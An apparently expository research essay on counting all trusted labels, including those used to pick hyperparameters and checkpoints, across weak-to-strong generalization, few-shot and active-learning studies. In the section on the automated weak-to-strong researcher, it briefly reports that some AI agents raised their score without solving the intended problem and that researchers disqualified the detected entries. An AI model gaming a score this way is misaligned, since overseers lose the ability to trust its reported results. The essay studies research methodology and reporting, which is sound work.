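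### What later studies used for selection

Practice has become more varied, as three later studies show. Lang and colleagues replaced some weak labels with the student's own answers. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, filtered weak answers to mathematics problems. The research group EleutherAI repeated the original language experiments with openly available models and tried several modifications.

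| Study | Learning rate and length of training | Settings specific to the method | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, language tasks | Smaller models and 8 of 22 datasets | Smaller models and 8 of 22 datasets | Weak validation labels |
| Lang and colleagues | Defaults from OpenAI's code | One set of values for all datasets, source not stated | Not stated |
| Shi and colleagues | Not stated | Many thresholds, with the best test score as the headline | Not stated |
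| EleutherAI | Not stated | Mostly not stated | Weak validation labels |

A study marked "not stated" may have used no trusted labels. Lang and colleagues trained every model for two passes over the data, using OpenAI's released code and its default hyperparameters. That code, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), evaluates the model during training only if the user changes a setting, so by default it returns the last checkpoint. The original paper instead used weak labels to decide when to stop training early.

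The origin of the code's learning rates is less clear. One comment describes them as "not particularly tuned", but a later error message describes them as "tuned on batch size 32". Either way, a study that adopts these learning rates uses no new labels, though it may benefit from labels OpenAI used on the same datasets.

#### Labels from another dataset

Lang and colleagues add a classifier that predicts whether the large model can already answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on the large model's own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, smoothed somewhat towards the labels of similar questions. The threshold and three other settings are the same in all the experiments, so tuning on each dataset separately seems unlikely.

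Training the classifier requires trusted labels. Lang and colleagues had the large model answer science questions from ARC, a separate dataset, and marked each answer right or wrong. Because these labels come from another task, they should be reported alongside the target task's budget rather than counted in it. Lang and colleagues don't state how many they used.

An ablation (a test with parts of the method removed) dropped the classifier, and with it all the ARC labels. The method still kept about 70% of its gain over ordinary fine-tuning on SciQ and 56% on BoolQ, but none on CosmosQA. The trusted labels therefore helped most on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension task, and least on SciQ, the dataset most similar to ARC.

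In another version, the student learned from the weak labels and the ARC labels together, but the classifier didn't choose between labels. This version kept 75% of the gain on SciQ, 67% on BoolQ and 36% on CosmosQA, so some of the benefit may come just from training on additional trusted data. Lang and colleagues didn't test a natural comparison, a student fine-tuned directly on the correct ARC answers.

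#### Thresholds chosen on the test set

In the method of Shi and colleagues, the weak model answers each problem ten times, and the most common answer becomes the weak label. The large model trains only on labels whose share of the ten answers reaches a threshold. The fine-tuned model then answers the discarded problems, a second threshold filters its answers, and a fresh copy of the large model trains on both filtered sets.

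The paper describes no validation set. Its appendix gives the test score for every pair of thresholds tried, and the headline result in each case is the highest of these scores. With Llama 3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the weak model scored 74.80% and the ceiling was 80.36%. Accuracy rose from 75.20% with ordinary weak-to-strong training to 81.50% with the best thresholds. Because the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is only 5.56 points, this 6.3-point gain raises PGR from 7% to 120%, and each of the 1,319 test questions is worth about 1.4 PGR points.

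Shi and colleagues publish all the scores, so readers can calculate the average score a developer would get by picking at random from the settings tested in the second stage.

| Models and test | Settings tried | PGR, ordinary training | PGR, average setting | PGR, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 16 | 7% | 104% | 121% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 15 | 36% | 86% | 121% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 16 | 51% | 84% | 90% |
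| DeepSeek, MATH | 13 | 66% | 101% | 127% |

An average setting keeps between 57% and 86% of the reported gain, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on using the test labels to choose thresholds. On GSM8K with Llama 3, even the worst of the 16 settings beat ordinary training by more than four accuracy points.

The best setting there may beat the average mostly by luck. The 16 accuracies have a standard deviation of about 0.58 points. If, for any two models, exactly one was right on 10% of the questions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.62 points. A developer who used these thresholds on new problems should therefore expect accuracy close to the average.

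The first-stage results on MATH, a set of harder problems, are less favourable. With the DeepSeek models, the test score ranged from 12.0% to 21.2% depending on the threshold, and four of the seven thresholds did worse than ordinary training. The average was 16.8%, the same as ordinary training, so the benefit of filtering in that stage depended completely on knowing which threshold to use. Shi and colleagues then built the second stage on the three thresholds with the best test scores, so the 101% in the table already includes some selection on test labels. They acknowledge that the best thresholds vary a lot between tasks and leave automatic selection to future work.

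Shi and colleagues also checked the DeepSeek results on a test set of about 5,000 problems instead of 500. The setting with the highest score on the smaller set fell from a PGR of 127% to 107%, and its lead over the ceiling shrank from 2.2 to 0.8 points of accuracy. They attribute the lower PGRs to the weak model's lower score on the larger set. Part of the drop is expected, because a setting picked for its high score on a noisy test tends to score lower on a second one. The method still clearly beat the weak model and roughly matched the ceiling.

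For Llama 3 on GSM8K, training on the test labels would probably not have worked better than selecting with them. The ceiling model, trained on about 7,000 problems with correct solutions, scored 80.36%, slightly below the average setting's 80.60%. A model trained on only 1,319 correct solutions would be unlikely to do better than the ceiling model. The advantage therefore seems to remain when the test labels are counted in the trusted-label budget. However, the developer of the weak supervisor, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had already trained it extensively, using an unknown number of trusted labels.

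#### Stopping on weak predictions

EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B and reported which labels each part of its data used. The supervisor trained on ground truth, and the student trained on the supervisor's predictions. The validation set used for early stopping was also labeled with the supervisor's predictions, and the test set had ground truth. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve, so the basic weak-to-strong effect doesn't depend on using trusted labels to choose a checkpoint.

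The modifications mostly failed. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. EleutherAI also tried simple classifiers on the large model's internal activations, varying the classifiers' settings and the layer the activations came from. It plotted each variant's performance, apparently measured against ground truth, and found none that was obviously better. Comparing variants on true labels can make a method seem better than it is, so it can't explain a negative result.

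#### Training the student on the trusted labels

None of these three studies trains the student directly on trusted labels that another study would use for selection. The closest test in the original work is a side experiment in which Burns and colleagues used ground-truth labels to train only a linear classifier on a large model's final activations. The classifier averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks. Accuracy rose to 78% when they fine-tuned the large model on weak labels before training the classifier on ground truth. Fine-tuning the whole model on ground truth gave 82%.

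Weak labels were therefore useful to a developer who could train only a linear classifier, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning with that many trusted labels worked even better. Burns and colleagues don't say how many trusted labels the classifier used, and they didn't repeat the experiment with a few dozen or a few hundred. Mallen and Belrose did vary the number of trusted labels, so their study is more informative about when weak labels are worth having.

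### Searching for a method with unlimited scoring

The largest use of ground truth for selection comes from an experiment in which AI agents searched for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel at Anthropic. Each copy could propose ideas, write code, train models and share its findings with the others. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

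The agents had no access to training or test labels other than the weak supervisor's predictions. However, they could send test-set predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned the performance gap recovered (PGR). After five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

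Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "our test set is a validation set". Every test label influenced every score, and the agents used the scores to decide which ideas to drop or develop. All of those labels therefore count towards the trusted-label budget of the chat result, but the post doesn't give the number of labels or submissions. The agents also chose each new experiment in response to earlier scores, which is when reusing a test set can be most misleading. Some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the intended problem, and the researchers disqualified the entries they detected.

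The 0.23 result also relied on trusted labels, since the two researchers reported the best of their four methods and presumably judged their tuning by ground-truth scores. But the agents made far more attempts, which gave them more opportunities both to find a real improvement and to benefit from chance.

#### Transfer to other tasks

Better evidence comes from tasks that played no part in the search. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to judging whether answers to mathematics problems and pieces of code were correct. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a summary published on 14 April 2026, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the best result from human tuning was about half as high. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that it relies heavily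 on the large model's answers before training, which were much less accurate for code.

A method that only exploited chance features of the chat test set would not have done this well on mathematics. But the transfer scores may also partly reflect selection. The researchers fixed the components of each method but allowed hyperparameter tuning on the new tasks. They don't state which labels they used for that tuning or how many settings they tried. If they used ground-truth labels, those labels belong in the budgets for mathematics and coding.

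A trial on Anthropic's production training system was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from the untrained student's own preferences, and uses the estimates to correct the labels. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise. On the production data, the student's preferences were too weak to help much with the corrections. The researchers tried only one simple way of eliciting them and suspect that a better one might work.

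Anthropic's summary describes this as a trial of the agents' "most effective method", but according to the research post, the method had a PGR of 0.78 in the search, well below the best method's 0.97. The trial is therefore evidence that a good score in the search doesn't guarantee a benefit elsewhere, but it doesn't show how the best method would have done.

#### A cost for one task or for many

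The scores can be counted as a use of trusted labels on the target task. Someone who wants a model of chat preferences and has enough correct labels to score hundreds of hours of experiments could train the student on those labels instead. A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 1 is defined as the large model's performance after training on the correct labels of the training set. With about as many labels as that training set, direct training would probably match the PGR of 0.97 in a few training runs. With far fewer labels it might not, and the published results don't include direct training as a baseline.

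One can also see the search as work done once, on tasks with known answers, to produce a training method rather than a chat model. Some of the methods are simple enough to copy in a few minutes. One of them, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student for two passes on the half of the data where the weak supervisor is most confident, then for three passes on all the data at half the learning rate. Applying this method to a new task takes no trusted labels, although scores on the chat task may well have influenced the choice of these numbers.

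If a search uses N trusted labels and m later tasks reuse the method, each with t labels of its own, the average is N/m + t trusted labels per task. With N = 5,000 and m = 50, the search adds only 100 labels per task. The average then depends mostly on t, which is zero only if the method works without further tuning. The published transfer tests allowed tuning, so they don't show that the method works without it.

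The second reading also requires some way to notice when a method fails to transfer. On coding, one of the two methods helped and the other did harm, and a developer without trusted labels couldn't have told which was which. EleutherAI similarly argued from its own mixed results that people supervising more capable models would still need a "validation set" with a more reliable signal than ordinary human judgement. This check can be much smaller than a tuning set, since a hundred trusted labels are usually enough to pick the better of two similar models when the gap is five points.

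For tasks that people can't judge at all, even those hundred labels may not exist. Developers would then have to rely on how consistently a method had worked on tasks with known answers, with its hyperparameters fixed in advance. Wen and colleagues recommend searching on several datasets at once and testing the results on new ones. This would provide that kind of evidence if no further tuning were allowed during the tests.

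## Redrawing label-efficiency comparisons with every label counted

Papers often support the claim that a method saves labels with a label-efficiency curve, which plots test performance against the number of trusted labels. If the horizontal axis counts only training labels, a method that relies on a large validation set is plotted too far to the left. The redrawn comparison places every point at the method's full trusted-label budget. Test performance doesn't change, but the apparent saving can shrink, or the method can turn out to need more labels than its baseline.

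### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A gold-only baseline reaches the accuracies below, and its label totals include any labels its developer used to choose settings.

| Trusted labels | 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 78% | 83% | 86% | 88% |

A second method also learns from weak labels. It reaches 86% after training on 100 trusted labels, and its developer used another 1,000 to choose hyperparameters and a checkpoint.

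| What the count includes | Method's labels | Accuracy | Baseline's labels for that accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels only | 100 | 86% | 600 | Method needs a sixth as many |
| All labels | 1,100 | 86% | 600 | Method needs 1.8 times as many |
| All labels, with 20 for selection | 120 | 83% | 300 | 2.5-fold saving |
| All labels, with ten tasks sharing the 1,000 | 200 per task | 86% | 600 | Threefold saving |

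Someone who already has 1,100 labels would do better to train on them directly, which gives 88% accuracy. But the method may not need 1,000 selection labels. In the third row, the developer has only 20 selection labels and sometimes picks a worse checkpoint, which lowers accuracy by three points, yet the method still clearly beats the baseline at that budget. Judging the method therefore requires a curve of its accuracy against total labels, with a rule fixed in advance for dividing each total between training and selection. Choosing the best division from the test scores would again use test labels for selection.

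The result also depends on counting every label the baseline uses. Suppose its developer had trained on 600 labels but tuned the learning rate and stopping point on the same 1,000 selection labels. The baseline would need 1,600 labels to reach 86%, and the weak-label method, with 1,100, would need about 30% fewer. Choe and colleagues avoided this problem in their corrected baseline by tuning on a fifth of its labels before training on all of them.

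### A real curve

*ε-Seg++* reports a curve with a large fixed validation set. With 2,500 training labels, the two-dimensional version of its method matched what its predecessor, ε-Seg, achieved with about 9,000. Both used the same 98,000 validation labels to choose checkpoints. The new method therefore needs about 3.6 times fewer training labels, but only about 6% fewer labels in total (100,500 compared with about 107,000). The difference is about 6,500 labels either way, so differences are worth reporting as well as ratios.

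Biologists can't use either ratio to decide how many labels to collect, because someone who can collect only 2,500 training labels won't have 98,000 for validation. *ε-Seg++* acknowledges this and also tests smaller validation sets. With 20,000 training labels, choosing the best checkpoint on all 98,000 validation labels gave a mean Dice score of 0.817. (The Dice score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, and 1 is perfect.) Averaging the predictions of the five best checkpoints according to only 5,000 validation labels gave 0.835. The larger validation set may have been less useful because it came from different cell volumes than the test data, so the extra labels would only have made the checkpoint ranking more precise for those volumes, and that ranking didn't hold on the test data.

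The paper also compares its models with D3PM, an earlier method, by the total number of training and validation labels. D3PM scored 0.880 with 41,892 labels. With 16,124 labels, the three-dimensional versions of ε-Seg and ε-Seg++ scored 0.883 and 0.874, so both roughly matched D3PM with 2.6 times fewer labels. This probably overstates the saving, because D3PM's score comes from its last checkpoint, and its 16,069 validation labels therefore seem to have played no part in it. Without them, D3PM used 25,823 labels, 1.6 times as many as the new models. Each score also comes from a single training run.

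This count is still incomplete, because the experiments that settled the architecture of ε-Seg++ used all 98,000 validation labels. By the rule of Perez and colleagues, those labels belong in the budget for this dataset. A laboratory that applied the finished architecture to another kind of cell could count them as shared between tasks, but the paper reports tests on only one dataset, so it doesn't show how well the architectural choices transfer.

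### Comparing methods and planning a project

Giving every method the same large validation set is reasonable if researchers want to know which method does best when all of them can be tuned well, since the shared labels add the same amount to every total. But a project manager deciding how many labels to buy can use the resulting curve only if the validation sets behind it are as small as the project's would be.

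The ranking of methods can also differ between the two questions. A method with many sensitive settings gains more from a large validation set than one that works with its defaults, so it may lose its lead when validation labels are scarce. The comparison is even weaker if only one of the methods is tuned separately on each task.

*LAMP* averaged 83.3% over eleven image datasets with 16 training images per class, against 83.0% for an earlier method, CLIP-LoRA. LAMP chose its settings separately for each dataset using labelled validation images, which it says it leaves out of the budget, whereas CLIP-LoRA shares its hyperparameters across tasks. On EuroSAT, a satellite-image dataset, the full validation set has 540 images per class, so the "16-shot" result used 556 trusted labels per class. For ImageNet, LAMP followed earlier work in using the same 50,000 images to choose settings and to compute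 the score. The 0.3-point lead is therefore poor evidence that LAMP would be better for someone with only 16 labels per class. LAMP's lead over its own simpler baseline is more informative because both use the same data and main settings, but that lead also depends on validation labels to choose the mixture of predictors.

### When tasks can share selection labels

In the invented example, sharing the 1,000 selection labels between two tasks brings the average to 600 labels per task, the same as the baseline. With three tasks, the average falls to about 433, and the method uses fewer labels than the baseline.

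It matters where the shared labels come from. If each of ten tasks contributes 100 and the developer chooses one setting for all ten, each task uses 200 labels. If all 1,000 come from one task, the average is still 200, but that task has 1,100 labels and would do better with direct training, while the other nine have 100 each and use settings chosen with that task's labels.

The average is fair only if the developer carries the settings over unchanged, because any new tuning adds to the new task's budget. The reported accuracy should also come from tasks that reuse the settings. Suppose the settings suit the original task but give only 83% on the others. The baseline needs 300 labels to reach 83%, so at an average of 200 labels the saving on those tasks is at most 1.5-fold instead of threefold. The developer should divide by the number of tasks that use the settings, not the number that might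 later. The gold-only baseline should also be allowed to reuse settings, since a learning rate that works for direct training on one task will often work on the next.

*Few-shot classification in Named Entity Recognition Task* (2018) made this kind of trade-off early on. The task is to find names and similar expressions in text. The paper tuned its models on three common classes (organisations, dates and geopolitical entities), using about 19,000 labelled sentences, and reused the settings for all other classes. It argued that splitting 20 examples into ten for training and ten for validation would make the validation unreliable and the model worse, so it was better to assume that the same settings are best for every class. That assumption is doubtful for rare classes, because all three tuning classes had plenty of examples. Even if a hundred classes shared the tuning set, it would still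 add about 190 labelled sentences per class.

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* reports that T-Few succeeded on RAFT with the same recipe across new tasks and no further tuning, which makes a stronger case for sharing.

### Reporting rules

Perez and colleagues end their study with four recommendations for few-shot learning:

- Report every hyperparameter and prompt considered, and how the final one was chosen.
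- Count validation examples among the examples used.
- Once the algorithm is fixed, go straight to the test set without first checking the benchmark's validation set, and report the number of test evaluations, ideally one. Ablations on the validation set can come afterwards.
- Don't reuse hyperparameters that earlier work tuned on the same benchmark.

Zhu and colleagues make three recommendations for papers on weak supervision. A paper should report how it selected models and how much that selection relied on clean data. It should also report how many clean labels an ordinary few-shot method needs to match the new method. If the new method needs any clean data, even just for validation, the comparison should include continuous fine-tuning as a simple baseline.

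These rules fit together well. Perez and colleagues are stricter about hidden uses of labels, while Zhu and colleagues add the baselines that show whether the labels could have done more good elsewhere. A combined checklist might look like this, with invented entries for the method that uses 1,100 labels:

| What to report | Example entry | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Every use of trusted labels, with the number of distinct labels | 100 for training and 1,000 others for selection, 1,100 in total | Perez and colleagues |
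| Candidates tried | 40 hyperparameter settings with 10 checkpoints each | Perez and colleagues |
| Selection rule | Highest validation accuracy | Both |
| Number of test evaluations | One | Perez and colleagues |
| Gold-only baseline at the same total, and the total it needs to match the method | 88% with 1,100 labels; 86% with 600 | Both |
| Continuous fine-tuning, where both kinds of label exist | 89% with the same 1,100 labels | Zhu and colleagues |

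The last row can change which approach wins. In this extension of the example, the method loses to direct training by two points if the developer uses its 1,000 selection labels only for selection, but wins by one point if the developer also trains on them. Without that row, a reader might conclude that the weak labels were worthless, when the method lost because the developer hadn't trained on the trusted labels used for selection.

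The selection rule should have its own row because it can matter about as much as the method. In *ε-Seg++*, with 80 training labels, choosing checkpoints by Dice score instead of validation loss raised the score by an average of 0.143 across models, even though both rules use the same labels. At the same budget, the new architecture scored 0.159 higher than its two-dimensional predecessor.

A longer list of candidates needs more validation labels to avoid choosing a candidate that won by luck. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), which studies groups of language models that grade answers, divides all the human labels available before deployment into those that build or rank the candidate panels, those that fit a formula for combining the judges' grades, and those that choose the winner. It keeps the test labels separate and uses them only to check the decision afterwards.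 With a fixed total, a developer who wants to compare more candidates has to take labels away from building or fitting them. The alternatives are to compare fewer candidates or to prefer a simpler one unless a complicated one is clearly better.

### What benchmarks enforce

Some benchmarks limit the available labels instead of asking researchers to count them. RAFT, which Alex and colleagues designed for true few-shot learning, provides only 50 labelled examples per task. *FLEX* also withholds validation data for its test tasks, and even unlabelled data, because collecting and filtering text costs money too. Researchers can tune on other tasks, or on other classes of the same dataset, but must find one set of hyperparameters that works throughout. These designs enforce most of the first row of the checklist, but they can't show how many prompts or designs a team discarded.

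A shared task in bioacoustics comes closer to requiring a label count. According to the review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, the BioDCASE challenge held its first active-learning task in 2026. Entrants competed to choose the most useful animal recordings for experts to label, and the organisers fixed the data, the labelling budget and the evaluation procedure. Version 1.2 of the task's software, BaseAL, reports annotation cost alongside accuracy and can also apply a budget to the evaluation labels. Two of the review's authors developed BaseAL, so this isn't an independent endorsement, and the task covers a small area of machine learning.

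Elsewhere, papers seem more likely to disclose that they leave out validation labels than to count them. The same review calls a study "budget-complete" if it accounts for both training and validation labels, and finds that few if any of the 164 studies it covers qualify. *Less Is More in the Long Tail* (2026), which chooses images for annotators to outline, has a main budget of about 28,000 labelled image–category pairs. It states that this excludes the validation set, although that set guides both which images to label next and the choice of hyperparameters. LAMP is equally open about what it leaves out.

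### Small validation sets and noisy comparisons

Strict counting makes experiments noisier. If every method must choose its settings with 50 labels, one may win because it happened to get a helpful set of 50. Oliver and colleagues found that realistically small validation sets couldn't be used to distinguish between good methods, so a researcher might fear that strict rules would hide real progress.

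A researcher can measure a small-budget method precisely by repeating the experiment. Benchmarks have plenty of labels, so the researcher can draw many small validation sets, give the method only one at a time, and average the test results. If the chosen model's accuracy has a standard deviation of three points across draws, the average over 50 independent draws has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The budget for each result is still the size of one draw, because a user would have only one. But if the researcher then redesigns the method to improve the average, all the labels used to compute that average become selection labels.

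*ε-Seg++* used 50 draws in this way. It stored checkpoints during training and scored them afterwards, so the extra draws required no new training runs. A method that uses validation scores during training would need a new run for each draw, which can take a lot of compute. *FLEX* instead reduces the noise by giving all methods the same small training sets and asking researchers to report their results on each one. Two methods can then be compared set by set, so a hard set affects both.

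The spread between draws is also worth reporting, because a user with one small validation set may get an unlucky one. To assess a method, Zheng and colleagues test the models from all the training-validation splits and report the mean and standard deviation. To get the best performance, they keep the chosen hyperparameters, retrain on all the labels with several random seeds, and report the results.

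### Labels that a project needs anyway

A project needs some trusted labels to evaluate its model before using it, whatever method it chooses. One could therefore argue that selection labels add nothing to the label budget. Zhang, Cai and colleagues mention the same need when they describe the argument against weak supervision that if a project must collect 50 clean labels anyway, it may as well train on them.

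Labels used only to evaluate the finished model add the same number to every method's label count. Once they help choose the model, they count as selection labels, and the team needs fresh labels for an unbiased estimate of the model's performance. A team willing to use its evaluation labels for selection should also consider the gold-only alternative of training on some of them.

For planning, the total should include evaluation labels, which make most percentage savings smaller. Across seven studies in the biodiversity review, active learning needed an average of 64% fewer training labels than random choice. If a project cuts its training labels by that much, from 1,000 to 360, but needs 1,000 more for evaluation either way, its total falls from 2,000 to 1,360, a saving of 32%. The project can't simply reuse the 360 for evaluation, because active learning picks unusual and difficult recordings,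 on which a model does worse than in normal use.

### Labels that differ in cost

Counting labels gives them all equal weight, but an expert may confirm a clear bird call in seconds and spend much longer on a faint one. Active learning tends to pick the ambiguous cases, so it can reduce the number of labels more than it reduces labelling time. A label count also leaves out the expertise needed to write labelling rules.

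Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as one label. In the comparison with D3PM, ε-Seg++ needed 10,000 labels for 10,000 image patches because it uses only the class of each patch's central point. D3PM needs a labelled point for every class present in a patch, so the same patches required about 25,800 labels. Counting patches would have missed most of the labels D3PM needed.

The remedy is to report the number of labels of each kind and the time or price per label, so that readers can apply their own costs. In the invented example, the method uses 100 training labels and 1,000 selection labels, while the baseline uses 600 training labels. The baseline is cheaper if all labels cost the same, but the method is cheaper if a selection label costs less than half as much as a training label. This could happen when annotators draw outlines for training but only approve or reject a model's outlines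 for selection. In ordinary classification, both kinds of label take the same work, so the total count is a fair measure of cost.
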